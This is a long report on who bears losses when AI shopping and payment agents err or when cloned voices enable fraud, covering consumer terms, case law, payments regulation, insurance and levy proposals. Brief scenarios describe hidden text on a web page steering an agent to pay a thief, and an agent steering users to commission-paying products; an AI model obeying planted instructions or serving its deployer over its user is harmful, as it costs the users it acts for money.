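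European consumers get better terms under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Britain. The company promises reasonable skill and care, does not cap its liability to consumers and lets them sue in their local courts. It also appears to accept responsibility for losses it causes that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Agents' mistakes are foreseeable, since OpenAI warns users about them. However, the service terms that make users responsible for their agents' transactions take priority if the two conflict. A court might have to decide whether European or British law on unfair terms allows this.

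Anyone who uses the agent for work loses most of this protection. If an agent orders the wrong boiler for a self-employed plumber in Leeds, the cap and California law both apply.

EU consumers also have a legal guarantee that a digital service will work as it should. The main remedies are a repair, a price reduction or cancellation, so a consumer might get back part of a €20 subscription. Whether the family could also claim the price of the flights depends on national law. Few users will know this. Birhane (2026), who analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective, notes that people don't understand such terms well and may be surprised by some of the implications.

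### *Moffatt* and the chatbot's promise

An AI company might argue that the agent, not the company, made the mistake. Air Canada made this argument about its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and lost. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

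Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they will probably agree with it on this point. Software can't own property or pay damages, so under American law responsibility for what it does must fall on a user, developer, operator or other legal person, according to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the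 harm (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). The claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

*Moffatt* helps most against a seller. If the airline's sales agent wrongly tells the family's agent that a fare includes checked bags, the family can hold the airline to that statement or claim that it misled them. The airline might reply that nobody in the family read the statement, whereas Moffatt relied on what the chatbot told him. A court would have to decide whether people can rely on a statement that only their software received.

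The Air Canada case is less help against the family's own deployer. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had not produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, while AI companies have written their terms with such claims in mind. Warnings about errors have also helped an AI company in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

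A claimant could also argue that the company supplying the AI is an agent of the business using it. PYMNTS describes a court letting discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable. But that theory rests on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, and no equivalent statute seems to exist for an AI agent that buys the wrong ticket.

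So far a merchant has had more success in court than users have. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging into Amazon accounts at users' request. The court held that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the users'. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals.

### When an American agent provider takes on a bank's duties

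Consumers can't sign away their rights under Regulation E, so a liability cap in an AI company's terms would not limit a claim under the regulation. It is harder to show that the regulation applies to the company. According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.14 Electronic fund transfer service provider not holding consumer's account*, a company that doesn't hold the consumer's account has most of a bank's duties if it issues a card, code or other means of reaching the account and has no agreement with the consumer's bank about that access. The CFPB says elsewhere that this happens only "in narrow circumstances".

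Suppose a start-up that has no agreement with the family's bank gives the family a code, which its agent uses to take money from their account through the ACH network. (The network's general rules don't normally count as an agreement.) A thief steals the code and takes $1,500. The family complains to the start-up, which must investigate and bear the loss above the family's limit, normally $50. It must also repay any resulting overdraft fees. The family gets four business days instead of two to report the theft of the code, and 90 days instead of 60 to report a transfer on their statement. The bank has few duties beyond listing the transfers on its statements and helping with the investigation.

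The rule might also cover some of the agent's own mistakes. The duty to correct "incorrect" transfers rarely helps against a bank, but here the family gave their instructions to the start-up itself. If they set a limit of $5,000 and its agent took $5,600, they could argue that the start-up had made an incorrect transfer. A purchase for the wrong weekend would be harder to call an incorrect transfer, because the payment went to a permitted seller for a permitted amount. No court seems to have ruled on either argument.

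ChatGPT Wallet probably falls outside this rule because it pays through the card networks. Under the official comments, an agreement among banks to honour each other's debit cards takes a service out of the rule, and the card networks' agreements look similar. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) bar outside companies' apps from using its services to make money transfers.

The rule therefore seems most likely to apply to small providers that work without the banks' cooperation, which are also the least able to pay. A provider can avoid the rule by making an agreement with the bank. This isn't necessarily bad for users, because the bank's ordinary duties then apply. The *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a guide for developers by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists these duties among the laws to consider. It also suggests logging what the agent did and sending large or risky payments to a human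 for review.

### When a European one does

A company needs a licence to provide a payment initiation service, which means ordering a payment, at a customer's request, from an account the customer holds at another institution. An agent that connects to a family's bank in Lyon and orders a transfer would normally have to belong to, or work through, a company with such a licence.

Article 46 of the new regulation, in the text from the Council of the European Union, forbids these providers to "modify the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction". They must also be able to refuse a payment for good reason, and they can't hold the payer's money. The bank is not allowed to check the consent that the customer gave the provider, so it has to rely on the provider's word. In return, the provider has to prove that the payment was authorised, but only for its own part in the payment.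 The current directive has similar rules, so banks do not have to wait until 2028 for this protection.

Suppose the family has agreed that the agent may pay travel companies, and hidden text on a web page makes it send €1,500 to a thief. If the payment counts as unauthorised, the bank must normally refund the family first. If the provider is liable, Article 56(5) then requires it to compensate the bank immediately. The family does not have to sue the AI company, and the liability cap in the family's contract with that company does not limit what the bank can recover.

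This does not help the family with the wrong weekend, because the agent changed neither the amount nor the payee, and the family had consented to both. Article 46 also barely covers an agent that picks a bad seller, because an agent can't modify a payee whom nobody has chosen yet.

An AI company can avoid this liability by providing only the model and the chat window while a licensed partner orders the payments. The regulation's recitals treat supplying data processing or a consumer-facing interface as a technical service, not a payment service, so long as the supplier never holds the money. The bank would recover its €1,500 from the partner, and the contract between the partner and the AI company would determine who finally paid. The partner would have good reason to ask for protection in that contract, but a small payment firm may not get it from a large AI developer.

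A deployer could make the bolder argument that it is a commercial agent. The regulation excludes some payments made through an agent who has authority to negotiate or conclude purchases for the buyer alone or the seller alone. Under the recitals, the exclusion does not cover platforms that act for both sides without giving either any real scope to negotiate. A deployer whose software negotiates only for the buyer might claim to fit the exclusion. If that worked, the rules would cover simpler AI agents but not the most independent ones, which is hard to justify. The European Banking Authority must write guidelines on the exclusion and could settle the point there.

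### Product liability covers the wrong kind of loss

A claim for a defective product requires neither a contract nor proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes. According to its recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself give rise to liability.

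If planted text makes a defective agent erase the family's photographs, the family may be able to claim the cost of recovering them under the directive, but they could not claim for €1,500 that the same text made the agent send to a thief. A company like Arup could not claim under the directive at all, because only natural persons can.

They might still sue under national law by proving fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order AI companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A shopping agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the directive would have given the family only limited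 help.

Similarly, American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses through product liability or negligence claims unless the parties had a special relationship. PYMNTS reports that lawyers expect claimants to accuse agents' developers of defective design, missing safeguards or failure to warn, and Florida's attorney general has already used this theory against OpenAI. A private claimant who lost only money would still have to overcome the rule on financial losses.

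Congress could change that by passing the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI companies, and its definition of harm includes financial injury. It will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

### Suing the maker of a cloning tool

The deceived father has no contract with the company whose tool copied his daughter's voice, so no contractual liability cap limits his claim. But he would have to prove that the voice was synthetic, identify the tool, and show that its maker owed a duty to a stranger. Few people record calls from family, and the first two would be hard to prove without a recording.

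A bank fooled by a cloned voice is in a better position, because banks often record customers' calls and experts can sometimes trace a recording to a particular tool. When automated calls imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a security company traced the voice to software from ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company.

Even with a recording, the claimant has to show that a better consent check would probably have prevented the loss. In the earlier invented example, a £50,000 check would have prevented 40 of 200 scams, saving victims £200,000. Suppose the criminals behind the other 160 would have switched to another tool or found a human mimic. Each victim can then show only a 20 per cent chance that the check would have saved their money, and civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent. All 200 claims could therefore fail, even though the check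 would have prevented losses of four times its cost.

Courts are also reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime. That reluctance should be weaker if the company knew about the crime. A company that received three reports that the same account was being used for fraud and left it open would be easier to sue than one that only sold a tool criminals could misuse.

### What consent checks exist

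In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products. Its testers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with the products from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. Those four companies had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent and relied on the user's word, for example by asking the user to tick a box. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, did more to prevent unauthorised cloning. The sample was small, and the companies may have changed their checks since.

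A tick-box does almost nothing to stop a fraudster, because he is already planning to lie to the victim. A better check is to have the speaker read out a sentence the company has just chosen, which a criminal with an old holiday video won't have a recording of. He might use another tool to generate the sentence, so the check works best if most companies adopt it.

Contracts remain the more common safeguard. OpenAI's Prompt-to-Voice creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Under OpenAI's service terms of November 2026, customers may not use it to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. They must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must not intentionally remove OpenAI's markers of its origin. The markers could help a bank identify the tool afterwards, if they are still detectable after a telephone call. The ban mainly gives OpenAI grounds to close an account.

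### Laws aimed at cloning

Recent laws tend to protect the person whose voice a tool copied rather than the person who lost money. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, allows claims over tools whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. The daughter might therefore have a claim that her father, who paid the £20,000, does not have. The "primary purpose" requirement excludes most commercial cloning services because they have many lawful uses, such as dubbing films and restoring the voices of people who have lost them.

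Regulators have mostly pursued whoever made or transmitted the call. After the fake Biden calls, the US telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), fined the political consultant behind them $6 million, and the telecom company that transmitted them agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC did not fine ElevenLabs. In February 2024, the FTC proposed banning the impersonation of individuals and making companies liable if they supply tools that they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for it. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Even if it did, the FTC would enforce the rule, and victims could not sue under it.

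### Whether cloning companies should pay

The case for liability is that the maker of the tool can act cheaply before anyone answers the phone. It now has little financial reason to do so, especially if a check would irritate paying users.

The cloning companies can answer that they don't choose the victim, tell the lie or receive the money. Makers of telephones and photocopiers, similarly, don't pay for the frauds their customers commit. A company facing unlimited liability for other people's crimes might withdraw features that honest users need, or verify everyone's identity, which would take away some of their privacy.

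The comparison with telephones is weak for a hosted service, which runs on the company's own computers. The company processes every request, can require consent each time, and can record who made each voice, so it has much more control than a company that sold a photocopier years ago. That control is a reason to hold the company liable if it skips a cheap, proven check or ignores reports of fraud, but not to make it pay for every scam, including those in which a criminal got past a good check. The EU's claim against platforms similarly depends on what the host knew.

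The harder objection is that criminals can use tools with no operator. When a developer publishes a trained model, known as an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on their own computer without any consent check. Coqui, a start-up, published a model that could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. People can still download the model, but the company shut down around the start of 2024, so nobody is left to add a consent check or to be sued. The EU's product liability rules also exempt free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

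A large company that releases an open model could at least pay damages, but it can't retract the model once people have copied it. Microsoft withdrew the code for its VibeVoice speech model in September 2025, soon after releasing it, because people were using it in ways the company had not intended, but copies were already circulating. Liability might have made Microsoft more cautious before the release, when it could still have prevented those uses, but liability would also discourage researchers from publishing harmless models.

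The more criminals would switch to open models, the weaker the case for suing hosted services. Installing a model takes some skill and a decent computer, so a consent check on a hosted service should stop some casual fraudsters. It is less likely to stop an organised gang, which needs only one member who can install the software.

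## Proposals for dividing AI losses and the incentives each creates

Most claims against AI companies would probably fail today, so lawyers, academics and payment companies have started proposing rules that settle in advance who pays for an agent's mistake. They disagree about who should pay, as do merchants. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* asked 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers whom they would hold mainly responsible if an agent spent £2,000 after its user had asked it only to research options. Eighteen per cent chose the AI company, 15 per cent the payment provider, 13 per cent the consumer and 9 per cent the merchant. A further 21 per cent wanted several parties to share the loss, and 24 per cent said it would depend on the circumstances and the contracts.

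### Who wants whom to pay

Leaving losses from agents' errors with the user needs no new law. CFES, an industry coalition, considers existing payments law largely workable for agents and wants companies to fill the gaps themselves. American law mostly treats an agent's mistake as the user's own, so this approach would leave many losses with users. Under many supplier contracts, business customers also bear the risk of an agent authorising the wrong payment, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

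The argument for making users bear the loss from their agents' mistakes is that they choose what to delegate and write the instructions, but they can't inspect the agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of a customer who needs to be in Paris, Texas, and whose agent books Paris, France. It discusses whether the risk of such mistakes is so well known that people accept it just by using an agent. That is hard to believe when nobody publishes how often agents get purchases wrong.

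Another option is for the bank to refund the user and then try to recover the money. The Consumer Bankers Association expects many people to turn to their bank for compensation whatever the law requires. Freshfields warns that if Britain extended its reimbursement rule, which covers deceived payers, to cover agents' errors as well, banks' losses could be large because agents can authorise payments so quickly. It suggests that banks share the risk with agent developers by contract.

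Support is also growing for making the AI company pay. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an academic proposal for certifying agents, similarly makes the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the user's authority, ignored withdrawals of permission and failures to keep records. It assigns responsibility for a risk to the party best placed to prevent or control it, but acknowledges that its economic model does not lead to a unique liability rule.

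Wagman wants to settle who bears the loss before disputes arise, for example by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She says companies can price and insure a risk once they know who bears it. She doubts that the companies now writing the technical standards will settle the question, because each would prefer someone else to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association is more hopeful about private rules, and suggests network rules that would apply to developers as well as banks and merchants. At its symposium, several people thought it was too early for new laws, and only a small minority favoured them. Some doubted that regulators could improve behaviour by shifting liability.

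### An invented example: 20,000 wrong purchases

Suppose users of one shopping agent make ten million purchases a year at $60 each. The agent gets 0.2 per cent of them wrong, or 20,000 purchases, and nobody can return the goods, so the loss is $1.2 million. The deployer could spend $400,000 to add a second model that compares each order with the user's request before the agent pays. This would halve the errors and reduce the loss by $600,000.

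| Who bears the errors | Does the deployer buy the fix? | Users lose | Bank loses | Deployer pays, including the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | No | $1.2m | $0 | $0 | $1.2m |
| The bank, which can't see the instructions | No | $0 | $1.2m | $0 | $1.2m |
| The deployer | Yes | $0 | $0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| The deployer, except for the first $10 of each error | Yes | $0.1m | $0 | $0.9m | $1.0m |

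If users bear the losses from errors, they lose an average of 12 cents per purchase. The fix would cost 4 cents per purchase and prevent 6 cents of losses, but an agent that had it and charged slightly more probably wouldn't win customers, because users have no way to compare error rates. They can limit the agent's permissions and check its purchases. A check that catches half the errors saves an average of 6 cents, which is worth 18 seconds of the user's time at $12 an hour. On a $600 purchase with the same error rate, a check is worth three minutes.

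People already seem to delegate in roughly this way. A survey by the payment processor Worldpay, cited by the Payments Association, found that shoppers in seven countries were most open to letting agents make routine purchases below $100, and few would let one spend more than $1,000. A deployer that faces no liability has little reason to make checking easy. Merchants would carry on as before, except that some users would describe an agent's mistake as a delivery problem.

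A bank that bears the losses from errors has a strong reason to prevent them but no good way to do so, since it can't tell which $60 purchases are wrong. It could require confirmation of every agent payment or refuse agent payments altogether. Goodwin notes that banks may restrict or forbid agents from using their cards and login details. If the bank earns 11 cents on each purchase and loses 12, it is better off blocking the agent, even though a fix costing 4 cents would have made the business profitable.

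The bank is also an easy target for false claims. If users falsely disputed 0.2 per cent of the correct purchases, its bill would roughly double. It would try to pass some of this cost on to merchants as chargebacks, and some merchants would block agents in response.

Giving the bank recourse against the deployer helps only if the bank uses it, and many banks would not bother to prove a $60 error. If banks recovered half of what they refunded, the fix would save the deployer $300,000 but cost $400,000, so the deployer would not buy it. Banks would have to recover at least two thirds of their refunds for the fix to cover its cost.

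A deployer that bears all the losses will pay for fixes, and it has a reason to test more and to narrow what the agent may do. But it may ask for too many confirmations, because those take up the user's time and cost the deployer almost nothing. Users have less reason to give precise instructions, since a bad guess by the agent only inconveniences them. Merchants have less to fear from agents, though a shop might be slower to accept returns if it knows that the deployer will refund the customer.

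If users bear the first $10 of each loss, the deployer still buys the fix, because preventing 10,000 errors that would each have cost it $50 saves it $500,000. If users bore more than $20, it would not. The $10 gives users little reason to be careful, although that is its intended purpose. Once the fix is in place, only one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong, so the $10 costs users an average of one cent per purchase, which is worth three seconds of their time. It also does little to deter false claims, because a successful one still pays $50. A better argument for the $10 is that it removes the smallest claims, which cost more to investigate than they are worth.

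The last two rules would be harder on small deployers than on large ones. If the fix costs the same for a business of any size, it pays for itself only above about 6.7 million purchases a year when the deployer bears everything, and above 8 million when users bear the first $10. A start-up with 500,000 purchases a year would save at most $30,000 by buying the fix. The start-up would have to bear higher losses per purchase than its larger rivals, license a better agent from one of them, or leave the market.

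Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) warns that holding providers responsible for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. With these figures it would not, since the deployer would pay 10 cents per $60 purchase. If the agent got 5 per cent of purchases wrong, the deployer would pay $3 per purchase without a fix, and the agent might well be uneconomic. But someone would bear those losses under any rule, and an agent whose benefits don't cover the cost of its mistakes may not be worth using.

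The example favours the deployer rules because only the deployer in it can take an effective precaution. If most errors came from users who forgot to mention their shoe size, it would be better to leave those losses with users. The deployer may also lack control over the precaution when a separate developer supplies the model. It can switch to a better model or ask the developer to share the losses, but a small deployer will rarely get the developer to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another case of misplaced blame, in which a person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability for an error, while whoever designed the faulty memory that caused it is not.

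### Paying only for a missed safeguard

Wagman cites the chip-card liability shift as a precedent, and the same idea would work in the example. If the deployer pays for every error unless it has installed the fix, it will spend $400,000 on the fix to avoid a $1.2 million bill. Users then bear the remaining $600,000 in losses, so they still have a reason to give clear instructions. The total cost is $1 million, the same as when the deployer pays for everything.

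As with Singapore's fixed list of duties, a deployer that has installed the required safeguard has no reason to buy a better one until somebody adds it to the list.

Participants at the bankers' symposium suggested a standards body that would certify agents, with restrictions on uncertified ones. Such a body could update its requirements faster than a legislature. But the Consumer Bankers Association acknowledges that it might represent the companies that write the standards better than it represents consumers. If deployers controlled the body, they would have an incentive to require only a few cheap safeguards.

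Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable or liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Strict liability is easier to apply to shopping agents because it doesn't require deciding which precautions were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, though it still requires deciding whether the agent made a mistake.

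### Proving that the agent got it wrong

Whether an agent acted "outside the instructions" is clear when a user sets a limit of $5,000 and the agent spends $5,600, but much less clear when she asks for "a good hotel near the beach". Who pays in these disputes could depend on how they are classified. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, observes that they don't look like system failures, and that the market will have to decide whether to treat them more like fraud, user error, a merchant's misplaced reliance or a badly designed product.

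American Express has published the most detailed answer so far. *The next generation of commerce* sets out terms, dated spring 2026, for protection that is not yet available. It would cover American credit card customers whose registered agent buys something that deviates from what they approved. The agent must have sent American Express a record of that approval, so the company would have the customer's instructions, unlike the bank in the example, which pays without seeing them. Customers would first have to try to return the purchase, and could then get back the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. The company could refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as a request for the "best" of something.

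Under those terms, the parents whose agent booked flights for 12 June could recover the $3,200 if they had approved 19 June. They would probably get nothing if the agent had drafted the wrong date and they had approved it without noticing. Excluding subjective requests encourages users to be specific, but it also leaves them unprotected when they rely on the judgement that makes an agent more useful than a search filter.

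American Express has commercial reasons to bear this cost. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026), Luke Gebb, an executive at the company, said that agents will improve and that confident customers will spend more on its network. A company spokesperson also expected fewer disputes because only verified agents will receive payment details. However, the promise to bear the cost gives the deployer little direct incentive to prevent errors unless American Express charges it for them or removes agents that make too many. American Express can also change the terms at any time.

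In most other arrangements, the bank never sees the user's request, and the deployer holds most of the evidence. Ashfords lists what a provider would need in order to reconstruct an agent's decision: the instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and why the agent did or didn't ask for confirmation. A user can't produce most of this, so a rule requiring her to prove the agent's mistake would in practice leave the loss with her.

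A fairer rule would require the user to say what she asked for and what she got, and require the deployer to produce its record of the transaction. If the record is missing, the deployer should lose the dispute, because otherwise it would gain by keeping poor records. *Delegation Rights* suggests this by making providers responsible for failing to keep a record. One drawback is the loss of privacy, because a complete log of someone's purchases can show their health, habits and money troubles.

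One symposium participant proposed adopting the dispute process used for American credit reports. A user could challenge an agent's decision and obtain the data behind it, and the company would have to investigate. This process suits a single loan refusal better than an agent that makes forty small purchases a week. Developers would also resist disclosing how their models work, although the log of the disputed purchase should usually be enough.

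Good records matter more as fake evidence gets cheaper to make. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) interviewed merchants and platform workers about customers who use AI to fake evidence for refund claims. The fakes cost almost nothing to make, and merchants have the harder task of disproving them. A false claim that an agent ignored its instructions is easier to check, because the deployer already has a record of what the user told the agent. This is another reason to send such claims to the deployer rather than to a bank, which has a record only of the amount.

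### Whether insurers will cover agents' errors

A deployer that has to pay for errors will want insurance, but insurers have been moving the other way. ISO, an organisation that writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, according to Carrier Management (2026). Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*

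These exclusions matter less for wrong payments than the headlines suggest. The ISO forms apply to general liability policies, and the main one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The loss from a $60 order for the wrong headphones is none of these, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid for it even without the exclusion.

Errors and omissions insurance matters more, as it pays when a company's professional or technical mistakes cost someone else money. Fenwick, a law firm, says such policies for technology companies could cover liability for software errors. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of policy, as well as for directors' and fiduciary cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). How widely such exclusions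 spread may depend on what customers accept at renewal. Jones Day (2026) advises companies that some older types of policy may still cover AI losses. A few insurers, including Munich Re's subsidiary HSB, have begun to sell AI-specific cover.

Several proposals would require insurance, deposits or bonds to cover losses. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making operators fully liable for their agents at first, then moving gradually towards insurance for every agent and cryptocurrency deposits that pay for any damage. At the bankers' symposium, one person suggested that states license AI providers as they license money transmitters, and require them to post bonds to cover consumers' losses. Others objected that this would burden start-ups. Getting money transmission licences in 49 states can take two years and cost $1 million.

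*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes building financial protection for the user into each transaction. As Fortune (2026) explains the scheme, a neutral party would hold the fee for a task such as making slides until the work was done. Holding the fee doesn't work when the agent has to spend the user's money before anyone can check the result, as with a holiday booking, so an underwriter would guarantee those tasks instead. The guarantee would protect the user without a lawsuit, but somebody would still have to decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

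Compulsory insurance makes sure that a small deployer can pay when it is liable. It doesn't determine who is liable, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. But if the insurer can't measure error rates and charges every deployer the same, a deployer saves nothing by paying to prevent errors, and the errors continue. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this moral hazard and argues that liability should depend on what the company did to verify and constrain its agent.

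*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses the measurement problem by linking the losses an insurer would pay to the agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and the customer's exposure. Better measurement would help with ordinary mistakes, but less with a faulty update that makes a million agents wrong on the same day. This is one reason other researchers have proposed mutual pools and public backstops.

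### A duty of loyalty

An agent can also cost its user money without making a mistake. Suppose a user asks for running shoes for less than $80. Two pairs are equally good, but one costs $60 and the other costs $70 and earns the deployer a 20 per cent commission. The agent buys the $70 pair, so the user loses $10 and the deployer earns $14. Because the purchase is within the user's instructions, none of the rules above would give the user a refund. A 20 per cent commission is realistic, since *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) reports that rate for an AI shopping service called Daydream.

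Wagman wants deployers to owe users an enforceable duty of loyalty, with disclosure of paid influence and independent checks on whether the agent followed the user's wishes. Brokers and financial advisers already have similar obligations. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change.

Human agents already owe a duty of loyalty under the ordinary law of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests is limited, although they can deceive and manipulate users. The developer's conflict of interest is more immediate. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) accordingly discusses loyalty as a duty that developers owe users, which makes sense because developers choose how the agent ranks products and they can pay damages.

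The proposals differ in how strict the duty should be. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would require an agent to disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or decline to act. Disclosure is the weakest option for a shopping agent, because the user delegated the purchase to avoid reading about it. The Consumer Bankers Association describes a stricter model, the American ban on kickbacks for referring home buyers to settlement services. A similar law could forbid deployers from taking payment to steer purchases to particular merchants. Some deployers would then raise subscription fees, which users would at least be able to see.

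If bias from commissions added 50 cents to each of the ten million purchases in the example, users would lose $5 million, over four times what they lose from the agent's errors. Most users would never notice the 50 cents, and no one would dispute it. A right to claim would therefore do little without a regulator that can inspect how agents rank products and order deployers to hand over the commissions.

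### Deepfakes made with an unknown tool

Making AI companies pay when their software acts outside its instructions would not help a father who sends money after hearing his daughter's cloned voice, because the cloning tool did what the criminal told it to do. A rule that made the tool's developer pay would need a different basis, such as failure to check for consent to clone the voice, and someone would have to identify the tool.

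*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives mock jurors a case in which the victims can't prove which software made the fake voice used against them. An obsessive fan makes many fake recordings of an influencer crying that she has been kidnapped. He uses a general-purpose AI tool for one and conventional voice-cloning software for the others, then shares them all on a forum. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000. The police establish that the scammer used one of the fan's recordings but can't tell which, and they never find the scammer or the money. Since only one of the many recordings came from the AI company's tool, the couple would struggle to show that the company probably caused their loss.

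A refund from the bank avoids this problem, because nobody has to know how the criminal made the voice. A rule that penalises missed safeguards also avoids it, if the safeguards were the responsibility of the bank, telecom company or platform. Compulsory insurance for voice-cloning companies does not, because the insurer owes nothing until someone shows that a particular company is liable.

The US Federal Trade Commission's approach also makes a claim against toolmakers less likely. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* explains that the FTC holds companies responsible under consumer protection law for what their agents do. But its chair, Andrew Ferguson, earlier dissented when the agency penalised Rytr for a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a multipurpose tool stretched the agency's authority and could discourage innovation.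 The same argument would protect most voice-cloning companies.

A levy could make AI companies and platforms help cover losses without anyone having to trace each scam. British motor insurers already fund a similar scheme, which compensates the victims of drivers nobody can trace. *Acting with AI* describes academic proposals for insurance and guarantee funds to cover losses when it is hard to establish who caused them. A levy could also meet UK Finance's demand that technology companies share the cost of fraud.

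How a levy affects fraud depends on how the fund divides the bill among companies. In another invented example, criminals use the tools of ten cloning companies equally, and a fund pays victims £1 million a year, with each company contributing £100,000. One company could spend £20,000 on a consent check that would halve the losses from its own tool, from £100,000 to £50,000. If all ten always pay equal shares, the check cuts that company's bill by only £5,000, so it won't buy the check. A £30,000 discount for companies with a working check would make it worth buying.

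Platforms would be easier to charge for their share of the losses, because victims can often say where the scammer first contacted them. If 30 per cent of the losses began on one platform, it would pay £300,000. Halving those losses would halve its bill, giving it a much stronger reason to act than the cloning company paying an equal share. Platforms would dispute the figures, since victims are sometimes wrong about where a scam began. The PSR's plan to publish which services fraudsters use most could be a starting point.

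Under a levy on cloning companies, often no company would pay for scams that used open-weight models, so the hosted services would cover those losses too. They would have to raise their prices, and some of their honest customers would switch to the free models. The levy should therefore stay small, and most of the fund's money would have to come from platforms, telecom companies and banks.
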